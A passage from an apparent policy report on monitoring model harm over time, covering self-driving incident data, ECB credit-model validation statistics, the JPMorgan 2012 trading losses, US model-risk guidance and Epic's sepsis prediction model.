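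The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. If the calculation used all 48 months, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about three incidents per million miles to a rise of nearly one.

The incident count and the mileage are also both incomplete. The incidents come from press reports, so the rate could fall only because journalists lost interest in small robotaxi crashes. The mileage leaves out commercial driving, which grew quickly from 2023, so the true fall could have been steeper. California's own collision reports would provide a better incident count, if the mileage covered the same cars. To judge whether the cars are safer than human drivers, a supervisor would also need the human crash rate on the same roads, with minor bumps counted in the same way.

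Even so, the flat count alone would not show that the cars were driving far more miles per reported incident.

### What experts can add

Abraham and colleagues still think that experts who know the industry can draw conclusions from press data. They illustrate this with the self-driving incidents, without using the official figures. They first exclude Teslas and note that the few incidents elsewhere in the United States came from small tests, which leaves California. Next they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They then identify three turning points from the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion around June 2022, and Cruise's departure after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They say that two of these match important shifts in the official data.

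The match is loose, since the official change points closest to the two Cruise dates are December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months earlier. The researchers also worked through the example themselves, already knowing the history, instead of giving the reports to a panel that didn't. The assumption about safety is a bigger problem for a supervisor. If a faulty update made every car slightly worse, an expert who had assumed that this rarely happens would attribute the extra crashes to extra driving. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk. It can help a supervisor decide where to ask for mileage, but it can't replace the mileage.

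Their second example is deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. Nobody has a measure of total use to divide the incidents by, because anonymous users make deepfakes with tools that anyone can download. The team found 296 incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. As a stand-in for use, they counted the "stars" (bookmarks) that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake", then looked for a shift in what remained.

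They found a shift in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. For the next 43 months, the adjusted figure stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its average. They still found the shift with other half-lives for the stars and other statistical settings. But March 2022 is exactly 60 months after the start of the series, so the software may again have checked only every fifth month, and the date is probably approximate.

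Changing the half-life also doesn't test whether stars are a good measure of use. A programmer may star a tool to bookmark it and never make a deepfake, while a fraudster may make thousands without starring anything. If use grew faster than stars, wider use would look like greater danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

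The labels depend on judgement too. Under the full six-phase rules, deepfakes since 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated", meaning common but partly under control. The researchers instead chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any measure had structurally reduced the risk. A supervisor might respond very differently to the two labels.

Such labels can also spread quickly. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and within four days the *Guardian* ran a story about fraud on an "industrial scale", citing a "study". A database compiled from news reports can therefore lead to more news coverage, which may prompt people to report more incidents, much as publicity prompted late reports about rofecoxib.

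### What incident databases can and can't reveal

Press databases are most useful for finding kinds of harm that official forms leave out. California's collision form had no place to report a robotaxi that stopped in the road without hitting anything. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described emergency calls about stationary cars blocking traffic, some for hours. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV knew of such incidents only through social media and news reports. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. One clear description of a stalled car blocking a fire engine is enough to show that the problem exists and that someone should start counting cases.

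The reports also describe how a harm happened, and the number of genuine cases on record sets a minimum for the true number. They are much less useful for showing how common a harm is or whether it is increasing. Raw counts depend on reporting habits and how much a system is used, as well as how dangerous it is. Mengesha and colleagues add that people define and classify incidents inconsistently, so two counts may not cover the same thing, and that analysts may treat missing reports as an absence of harm. That would be a serious mistake with the self-driving data, because California recorded collisions in every month that both sources cover, including those with no press incident.

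These gaps affect the recording of slow-onset harm most. Mengesha and colleagues find that the databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm. Few other sources can correct this imbalance unless the law requires companies to report serious AI incidents.

Their remedy starts with a precise question of the form "among these people or uses, how many harmful events occur in each period?" An analyst then estimates harm and use separately, from the best sources available, and compares how fast each is growing. Comparing two periods is safer than trusting either total because a constant bias cancels out, but an analyst needs a more complete record to check that the bias has stayed constant.

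They call a risk "escalating" if use is rising and harm is rising faster, and "mitigating" if use is rising faster than harm. They call it "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak to tell, for instance when experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. The self-driving trend is probably unclassifiable, since the fall in incidents per mile could easily be chance.

### Counting the times a driver takes over

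Companies also had to list "disengagements" in California's yearly mileage reports. These were the times the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had ended the self-driving. Anyone could then compare companies by dividing each one's miles by its disengagements.

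The comparison was unpopular. In the *Verge* article *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, Hawkins called it a reminder of "how little we have to measure the success of autonomous vehicles". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that companies told the agency drivers often took over for routine or discretionary reasons that did not indicate a failure.

The companies' objection is sound, though they also had an interest in no longer reporting a figure that could embarrass them. The number of takeovers depends on the driver and the route as well as the software. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt may be testing more safely than one that tells them to wait, but it will report more disengagements. A company can also lower its figure by moving from busy city streets to quiet suburban ones. If the rate falls, a supervisor can't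 tell whether the software has improved or the drivers have become too trusting. The figure is also becoming obsolete, because nearly half the test miles in the year to November 2025 were driverless.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed making disengagement reports monthly and more detailed. The industry opposed this, and the department dropped the reports altogether. Under the current rules, a company testing with a driver must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably.

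This leaves out routine takeovers but gives companies more discretion. If a driver brakes because the car has not slowed for a cyclist, the company must decide whether that counts as a malfunction when the software was otherwise running normally. The DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure, but it may never hear about a takeover that the company classed as routine.

### The rules after 2025 and 2026

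California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, and they took effect the same day, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes if automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. A revised order took effect on 16 June 2025. It replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one and removed a separate ten-day requirement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

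| Record | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes, federal | One-day deadline | Five-day deadline |
| Minor self-driving crashes, federal | Monthly, with no damage threshold | Monthly, but companies can omit some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |
| Collisions, California | Within ten days, for testing permits | In the federal format, for all permits |
| Miles, California | Yearly, for testing permits | Monthly, for testing and deployment |
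| Takeovers, California | Yearly disengagement reports | Monthly reports of system failures |
| Stalled driverless cars, California | No required report | Monthly, including how long the car stood still and whether it blocked emergency services |
| Hard braking, California | No required report | Monthly, for testing permits |

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents these as better safety measures. Companies have 120 days before most of the new monthly reports become compulsory, in late August 2026. The mileage change is the most useful for detecting slow harm, because it adds commercial driving to the denominator and updates it every month. The DMV can also now respond to a problem by limiting a company's fleet, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

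The federal regulator, NHTSA, still lacks the mileage data it needs to calculate crash rates. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to report their miles or fleet sizes, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. Companies whose cars transmit detailed data may also report more crashes because they learn of more. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirmed that the agency would keep the order in its current form and planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. The notice describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. A single strange crash can reveal a defect, but the agency would need crash rates to detect a small increase in ordinary crashes.

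Both changes also make newer crash counts harder to compare with older ones. Since June 2025, the federal rules have let a company omit a crash if another vehicle hit its car, the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000 and nothing more serious happened. Many rear-end collisions fit that description, so crash counts may fall even if the cars drive as before. California's adoption of the federal criteria in 2026 causes a similar break in the state's data. Before treating a lower crash rate as an improvement, a supervisor would have to remove the same kinds of minor crash from the older reports, if those contain enough detail to identify them.

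## Bank credit models: the yearly figures sent to the European Central Bank

Supervisors can judge a crash count only if they know how many crashes to expect. Bank supervisors have an easier starting point, because a credit model predicts how many borrowers will fail to repay, and a year later the bank can count how many did. The largest banks in the euro area send this comparison to the European Central Bank (ECB) every year, along with the results of other tests, in the same format for every model. The figures can show that a model is slowly getting worse. However, the ECB collects them to make sure that banks can absorb their losses, not to protect borrowers.

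### Why supervisors check default models

A default model estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, called the probability of default (PD). A borrower is usually in default after falling 90 days behind on payments. The bank sorts its customers into rating grades, from safest to riskiest, and uses the PDs to work out how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

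An optimistic model saves the bank money. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion, and its model gives the loans an average risk weight of 50%. The bank then has €500 million of risk-weighted assets, and at the international minimum of 8% it needs €40 million of capital. If a new model lowers the average risk weight to 40%, the bank needs only €32 million for the same loans.

Banks therefore need permission from the ECB, which supervises just over 100 of them, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes*. The ECB (2026) reported in a March press release that its staff carried out 74 on-site investigations of models in 2025, more than 90% of them because a bank wanted approval for a new or changed model. Since 1 October 2026, a bank can usually start using a changed model soon after applying, if its own control staff confirm that the model meets the rules.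 If the change lowers the bank's risk weights, they can fall by no more than 2% until the ECB has inspected the model.

The ECB now plans to send its inspectors mainly where risks are higher, for example to models whose results look unusual compared with those of other banks. This should make the yearly figures more important, because their common format makes such comparisons possible.

Default models also affect borrowers. In its June guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to rely on the models' ratings when they approve credit, so a mistake in a model can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan or charge too much for it.

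### What the banks send

Banks used to choose their own tests, which made the results hard to compare. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) added a common set of tests for credit models and a template for the results. Each bank's validation staff, who check models independently of the people who build them, fill in a separate template for each approved model. They send it with their own longer report, which is due within a month of management's approval.

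The 2019 instructions still appear to apply. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) requires results for every approved model, with a standard spreadsheet for each credit model. It does not name the 2019 document, but the ECB does not seem to have published a newer version.

The figures can reach the ECB two years after the first defaults they include. They cover one year, and the ECB's guide gives the bank up to another year to finish and approve its checks. A bank reporting on 2025 could approve the results in December 2026 and send them in January 2027.

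Validation staff also give each model an overall mark on a four-point scale. A model has "major" deficiencies if its errors could change the bank's risk-weighted assets by 5% to 10%, and "severe" ones if they could change them by 10% or more. Because the scale measures errors by their effect on capital, an error that harmed thousands of people with small loans might barely affect the mark.

### Customers left out of the tests

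For a default model, the bank starts with everyone the model covered at the beginning of the year. Before running the statistical tests, it removes:

- customers whose ratings were more than 12 months old, or whose ratings relied on financial statements more than 24 months old
- customers who have the rating of a guarantor, such as a parent company, instead of their own
- customers with no valid rating, or whom the bank left out because of some other fault in its rating process

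The bank reports how many customers it removed for each reason. For outdated and transferred ratings, it also reports the average PD and the number of defaults. For customers removed because of faults in the process, the ECB asks only for the number.

The tests can understate the default rate when a bank excludes customers with faulty records. Suppose a model covers 1,100 customers and the bank excludes 100 of them for this reason. If 28 of the other 1,000 default, the tests use a default rate of 2.8%. If 12 of the excluded 100 also default, the rate for all 1,100 is 3.6%. A supervisor should treat a rising number of exclusions as a warning in itself, since people with incomplete records may well be riskier than average.

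The ECB has closed one similar loophole, in which a bank could improve a model's results by moving struggling customers to a different model. A default still counts in the original model's results if the bank moved the customer during the year.

The bank also counts overrides, which in this template are manual changes to a rating based on staff judgement. The count does not show whether staff were correcting the model's mistakes or introducing new ones. Customers with overrides stay in the tests, which use the final probability of default (PD), including overrides and any safety margin the bank has added. The results therefore describe the whole rating process, and a model can get worse for some time before the results show it. If a model predicts a PD of 1.6% and the bank raises this to 2% as a precaution, the true default rate can rise by a quarter before it exceeds the figure in the test.

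The template also includes the number of "technical defaults". These are customers who met their obligations but whom the bank recorded as in default because of a data error, a payment failure or a processing delay. This number is the closest the template comes to recording harm to customers, although the ECB collects it to check that banks recognise defaults properly.

### Predicted and actual defaults

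The bank uses the Jeffreys test to find out whether more customers defaulted than it predicted. If D of N customers default, the test describes the plausible values of the true default rate with a beta distribution, a curve for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The shape of the curve depends on two numbers:

a = D + 1/2 and b = N − D + 1/2

The p-value is the share of the area under the curve that lies below the predicted rate. It can be read as the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the bank predicted, so a small value suggests that the model underestimates defaults.

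Suppose the bank predicted a default rate of 2% for 1,000 customers, and 28 of them defaulted. Then a is 28.5 and b is 972.5. The curve centres on about 2.8%, and 4.1% of the area under it lies below 2%, so p is about 0.04. By the usual 5% standard, the bank has underestimated the risk. With 27 defaults, p would be about 0.06 and the model would pass. For 20 expected defaults, the simple alarm line from the first section, E + 1.645√E, is 27.4, so 28 defaults would also raise the alarm there.

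Twenty expected defaults are too few to detect a small error. If the true default rate were 2.4% instead of the predicted 2%, the bank would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the 28 or more defaults needed to detect the error. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rate would have to be about 60% higher than predicted.

Pooling results helps here too. Suppose ten banks each predict 20 defaults among 1,000 similar customers, and each has 24. For any one bank, p is about 0.18, which could easily be bad luck. Together they have 240 defaults instead of the predicted 200, and p falls to about 0.003.

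This calculation and the Jeffreys test both assume that one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely. In a recession, many borrowers lose their jobs or their customers at once, so defaults rise together. Banks also estimate default risk as an average over good and bad years. A sound model can therefore fail the test in a bad year, and a poor one can pass for several good years in a row. If all ten banks lend in the same country, their combined result may reflect a recession rather than a fault in their models. To tell the difference, the ECB would need to compare their results with those of banks elsewhere or with results from earlier recessions.

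The bank runs the test on the whole portfolio and separately on each rating grade. Testing by grade can reveal errors that cancel out in the total, such as too many defaults among supposedly safe customers and too few among risky ones. But running more tests produces more false alarms, and each grade's test covers fewer customers.

### Ranking safe and risky borrowers

A model can predict the right number of defaults and still be wrong about who will default. The bank therefore also calculates the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the model ranks customers by risk. The AUC can be calculated by pairing every customer who defaulted with every customer who did not. A pair scores 1 if the defaulter had the worse rating, ½ if the ratings were the same and 0 if the defaulter had the better one. The AUC is the average score, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a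 random one.

Suppose grade 1 is the safest and grade 5 the riskiest. Two customers default, one in grade 3 and one in grade 5. Four do not, one in each of grades 1 to 4. The defaulter in grade 5 is rated worse than all four, which gives 4 points. The defaulter in grade 3 is rated worse than two of them, which gives 2 points, and the same as one, which gives half a point. The AUC is 6.5 out of a possible 8, or 0.81.

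The bank then tests whether the ranking has become worse since it developed the model:

S = (AUC at development − AUC now) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the current AUC, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. Suppose the AUC was 0.80 at development and is now 0.75. With 28 defaults, s might be about 0.05, so S would be 1 and the p-value would be 0.16, too high to conclude that the model has deteriorated. With ten times as many customers and defaults, s would be about 0.016, so S would be just over 3 and the p-value about 0.001.

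A bank with few defaults can combine three years of data to get a steadier result. The test is then more sensitive to a lasting decline but slower to detect a recent one, because the two older years dilute the latest figures.

The AUC is always compared with its value at development, so a slow decline shows up even if each year's drop is small. A supervisor also needs the Jeffreys test, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks customers by risk. If every customer's risk doubled, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the Jeffreys test would show far more defaults than the model predicted.

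### Changes in the mix of borrowers

The last group of tests for default models concerns stability. The bank reports how many customers moved between grades during the year and how far they moved. It checks that long moves are rarer than short ones, as they should be if ratings change gradually. It also tests whether customers have become concentrated in fewer grades since it developed the model, because the ratings barely distinguish between borrowers if nearly all of them are in the same grade.

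Banks often measure such changes with a drift metric called the population stability index (PSI). The ECB requests it in the template for a related type of model, which estimates how much of a loan the bank will lose if the borrower defaults. The formula adds up one term for each category:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose a model expects low losses on 25% of loans, medium losses on 50% and high losses on 25%. A year later the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%. The three terms are 0.10 × ln(1.4) = 0.034, −0.05 × ln(0.9) = 0.005 and −0.05 × ln(0.8) = 0.011, which add up to 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, the mix is stable if the total is below 0.10 and has changed a great deal if it is above 0.25. The ECB's 2019 instructions set no cut-off.

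In the ECB's version, the expected shares are those at the start of the year and the actual shares are those at the end. That is a poor way to detect slow change. If the mix shifts by the same amount in each of the next two years, the index stays at about 0.05:

| | Low loss | Medium loss | High loss | PSI since the previous year | PSI since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% | – | – |
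| After one year | 35% | 45% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After two years | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| After three years | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Every yearly figure looks reassuring, although the mix after three years is very different from the original. Banks also report the number of loans in each category, so the ECB could notice this by comparing several years' templates, but a supervisor who received only the index could not. Anyone who asks an AI provider for a drift metric should insist that it show the change since a fixed reference period as well as the change since last year.

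### Harm to borrowers that the figures don't show

The PSI measures changes in how a model sorts people, not what happens to them. It can rise because the bank has started lending to students or because house prices have changed, even if no one has been harmed. It can also stay at zero while a model does harm, for example if the model has overestimated the same people's risk by the same amount since its launch.

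The Jeffreys test would not detect that mistake either, because it detects only predictions that are too low. Suppose the bank predicts a default rate of 2% and only 12 of 1,000 customers default. The p-value is about 0.97, which is excellent for the ECB's purposes because the bank holds more capital than it needs. But the bank treated its customers as two-thirds riskier than they turned out to be, and perhaps charged them more as a result.

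A bank can predict defaults accurately and still treat borrowers badly. It might sell loans that many people can't afford, predict that 10% of them will default, and charge enough interest to make a profit anyway. If exactly 10% default, p is about 0.5 and the model passes. The test compares defaults with the bank's prediction and doesn't assess whether the bank should have made the loans. Other borrowers may go without food or heating to repay in full, and they count as successes.

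The default template covers only existing customers, so it leaves out people whom the bank turned away. Because these people have no loan to default on, a model could wrongly reject thousands of good applicants without its default figures looking any worse. The template also has no breakdown by sex, ethnicity or age, so supervisors can't use it to detect differences between these groups.

The yearly figures that banks send to the ECB are good evidence about whether a bank has underestimated its losses, but they protect borrowers only indirectly, by making the bank less likely to fail. To detect slow-developing harm to customers, a supervisor would also need records of refused applications, the interest each borrower paid, and what happened to similar people whom other lenders accepted.

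### A consequence fixed in advance

The ECB's figures have an advantage over many of the records in earlier sections because banks have to respond to them. Under the ECB's guide, banks should set thresholds for their tests of predicted defaults, ranking, overrides and stability. If a result crosses a threshold, the bank has to investigate, inform senior management and correct the model if necessary. But each bank chooses its own thresholds, and what happens next depends on its investigation.

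International rules for trading-risk models leave less to the bank. These models estimate "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model will have 2.5 exceptions on average. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, divided the possible results into three zones and attached a capital requirement to each. The bank's capital for trading risk was roughly its average value at risk times a multiplier:

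| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in the 1996 rules | Chance of this result if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | About 0.03% |

A bank with an average value at risk of €100 million would need about €300 million of capital in the green zone and €400 million in the red. In the yellow zone, the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound, but in the red zone the supervisor presumes it is unsound. The newer version of the rules has lower multipliers but keeps the same zones.

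A model whose estimates are too low on 2% of days, twice as often as they should be, still has about a 44% chance of landing in the test's green zone. The test also doesn't measure the size of a loss, so a day on which the bank loses ten times its value at risk counts as only one exception.

Its strength is that the bank and the supervisor agree on what each result means before they see it, so they don't have to debate whether ten exceptions is a lot. Feedback is also quick, because a trading model makes a new prediction every day and the bank learns the next day whether it was right. Predictions of default take a year to check, and some harms from AI could take longer to appear. A supervisor would then have to wait longer for the count, but could still decide in advance what each count would lead to.

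### JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012

JPMorgan Chase had many warnings in early 2012 but no such automatic response to them. A team in its London office had built up enormous bets on whether companies would repay their debts, and those bets lost at least $6.2 billion that year. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the events from the bank's emails, risk reports and recorded phone calls.

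In January, the team's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row. Management temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk of the team's division. The breach disappeared, while the bets continued to grow. In May, after the losses became public, the bank went back to the old model.

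There were other warning signs. Between January and April, the division exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times. In February, another of the bank's models estimated that the bets could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the division dismissed the result as "garbage".

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, could have intervened earlier. Some of the breaches appeared in JPMorgan's routine reports to the OCC, but it did not investigate them. The bank also left out information that the OCC should have received, and the OCC was slow to notice. Its staff began asking serious questions only in April, after newspapers reported on the trades.

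The JPMorgan reports were more than reporting theatre, because their figures changed early and by a large amount as the danger grew. The weakness was that the bank could respond to a breach by raising the limit or replacing the model. A supervisor who relies on thresholds should therefore require the provider or deployer to report any change to a threshold or measurement method, and to calculate the figure with both the old and new methods for a while. In January 2012, that would have shown that the new model had lowered the estimate without the traders reducing the risk.

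### The American guidance of April 2026

After the 2008 financial crisis, American supervisors wrote guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, on how banks should build, test and monitor their models. For 15 years examiners used it to judge whether a bank had its models under control, but it did not create a common yearly template like the ECB's.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. However, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow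 it.

KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* points out that examiners can still object to poor risk management that leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But by then the supervisor may already have a serious problem, and monitoring is meant to find a faulty model earlier.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers ordinary statistical models for predicting defaults. However, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues.

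The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) justifies the wider change by citing 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The agencies wanted banks to concentrate on the models that matter most to them instead of applying the same procedures to every model. This aim is reasonable, since a bank can spend a lot of time documenting models that could do little damage.

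Critics worry more about the lack of guidance for newer AI. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models and was slowing their use, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent checker and performance thresholds. When several AI agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

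Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks the guidance leaves out. Harker (2026) thinks examiners already have tools they can use, as he writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Examiners have begun to ask about AI during routine visits, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. These conversations may uncover problems at individual banks, but they are less useful for finding a small error that many banks share, because each bank can describe its monitoring in its own way and the answers will be hard to combine.

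In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that the OCC used the same phrase in June. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published the request.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out, and its sixteen topics include testing and performance monitoring. Examiners can use it to decide what to ask about a model that approves loans, for instance. But it does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Neither the framework nor the April guidance requires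 a bank to send the OCC regular figures on how its AI agents perform or what happens to the customers they deal with.

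## A hospital sepsis model: measuring drift when treatment changes the outcome

A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults by waiting a year and counting the defaults, because predicting a default usually does little to prevent it. But hospitals use predictions to change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient is about to become dangerously ill and a doctor prevents it, the records show an alert followed by no illness, which looks the same as a false alarm.

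This problem affects models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose electronic records cover more than half of US patients, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

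### The original model at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552).

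Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, and most of those received antibiotics on time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

Epic said that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUC would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all possible thresholds.

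Most of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

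Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on what clinicians already suspected. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and used each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
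|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, so a hospital could have done as well by picking patients at random. The researchers suspect that the model relied on signs that clinicians already thought a patient might have sepsis, such as an order for a blood test.

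The earliest cut-off may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because the model had less data at that point and patients without sepsis often had more time to reach a high score. But even if the true AUC was a little above 0.5, staff learned very little new from the alerts. A supervisor who received only the 0.87 would have thought the model was excellent, so anyone who asks for an accuracy figure should also specify which predictions to include.

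These studies measured the model's accuracy, not whether it harmed patients. It could have harmed them if nurses took a low score as reassurance or stopped paying attention to alerts, but neither study shows that more patients died because of the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This version is trained on data from each hospital's own past patients. The first independent test in several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), was published more than three years later. It followed 227,091 hospital visits in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, with the original model running silently in the background for comparison.

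The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the moment clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis.

False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a supervisor could not compare hospitals by counting alerts at a single national threshold.

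The 60% also leaves out some patients. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. The older studies are therefore still relevant to some patients' care.

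### Changes in inputs and changes in harm

Supervisors can't wait three years for researchers to test each version of the model. A hospital can calculate a drift metric every week without knowing which patients had sepsis, but the metric only measures changes in the model's inputs, so it can give false alarms and miss real harm to patients.

The data hospitals fed into the model changed abruptly when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the original model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

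Some of this increase would have happened even if the model had worked as before, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and many of their healthier patients stayed at home. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new or sicker patients, many of whom may have needed urgent attention.

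The model may also have become less accurate. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses. But the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and alert counts alone can't distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

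Hospitals can still use the alert rate to decide when to investigate. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. Michigan switched its alerts off a week or two later, after nurses complained that there were too many. The population stability index, which banks use to track changes in their mix of loans, would have been less helpful. A rise from 9% to 21% gives an index of only about 0.1, which is on the border of "stable" by the usual rule of thumb.

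As with the bank models, a drift metric can also stay close to zero while a model does harm. The original model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan in an ordinary year. A hospital that used that year as its reference period would have measured no drift as long as similar patients kept arriving.

The relationship between the model's inputs and sepsis can also change. If a resistant strain of bacteria spreads, patients with the same temperature, blood pressure and test results could become twice as likely to develop sepsis. The model would give them the same scores as before, which would now understate their risk by half. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept drift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients changes. A hospital can detect covariate shift from the model's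 inputs, but it needs patient outcomes to detect concept drift.

### How successful treatment makes a model look worse

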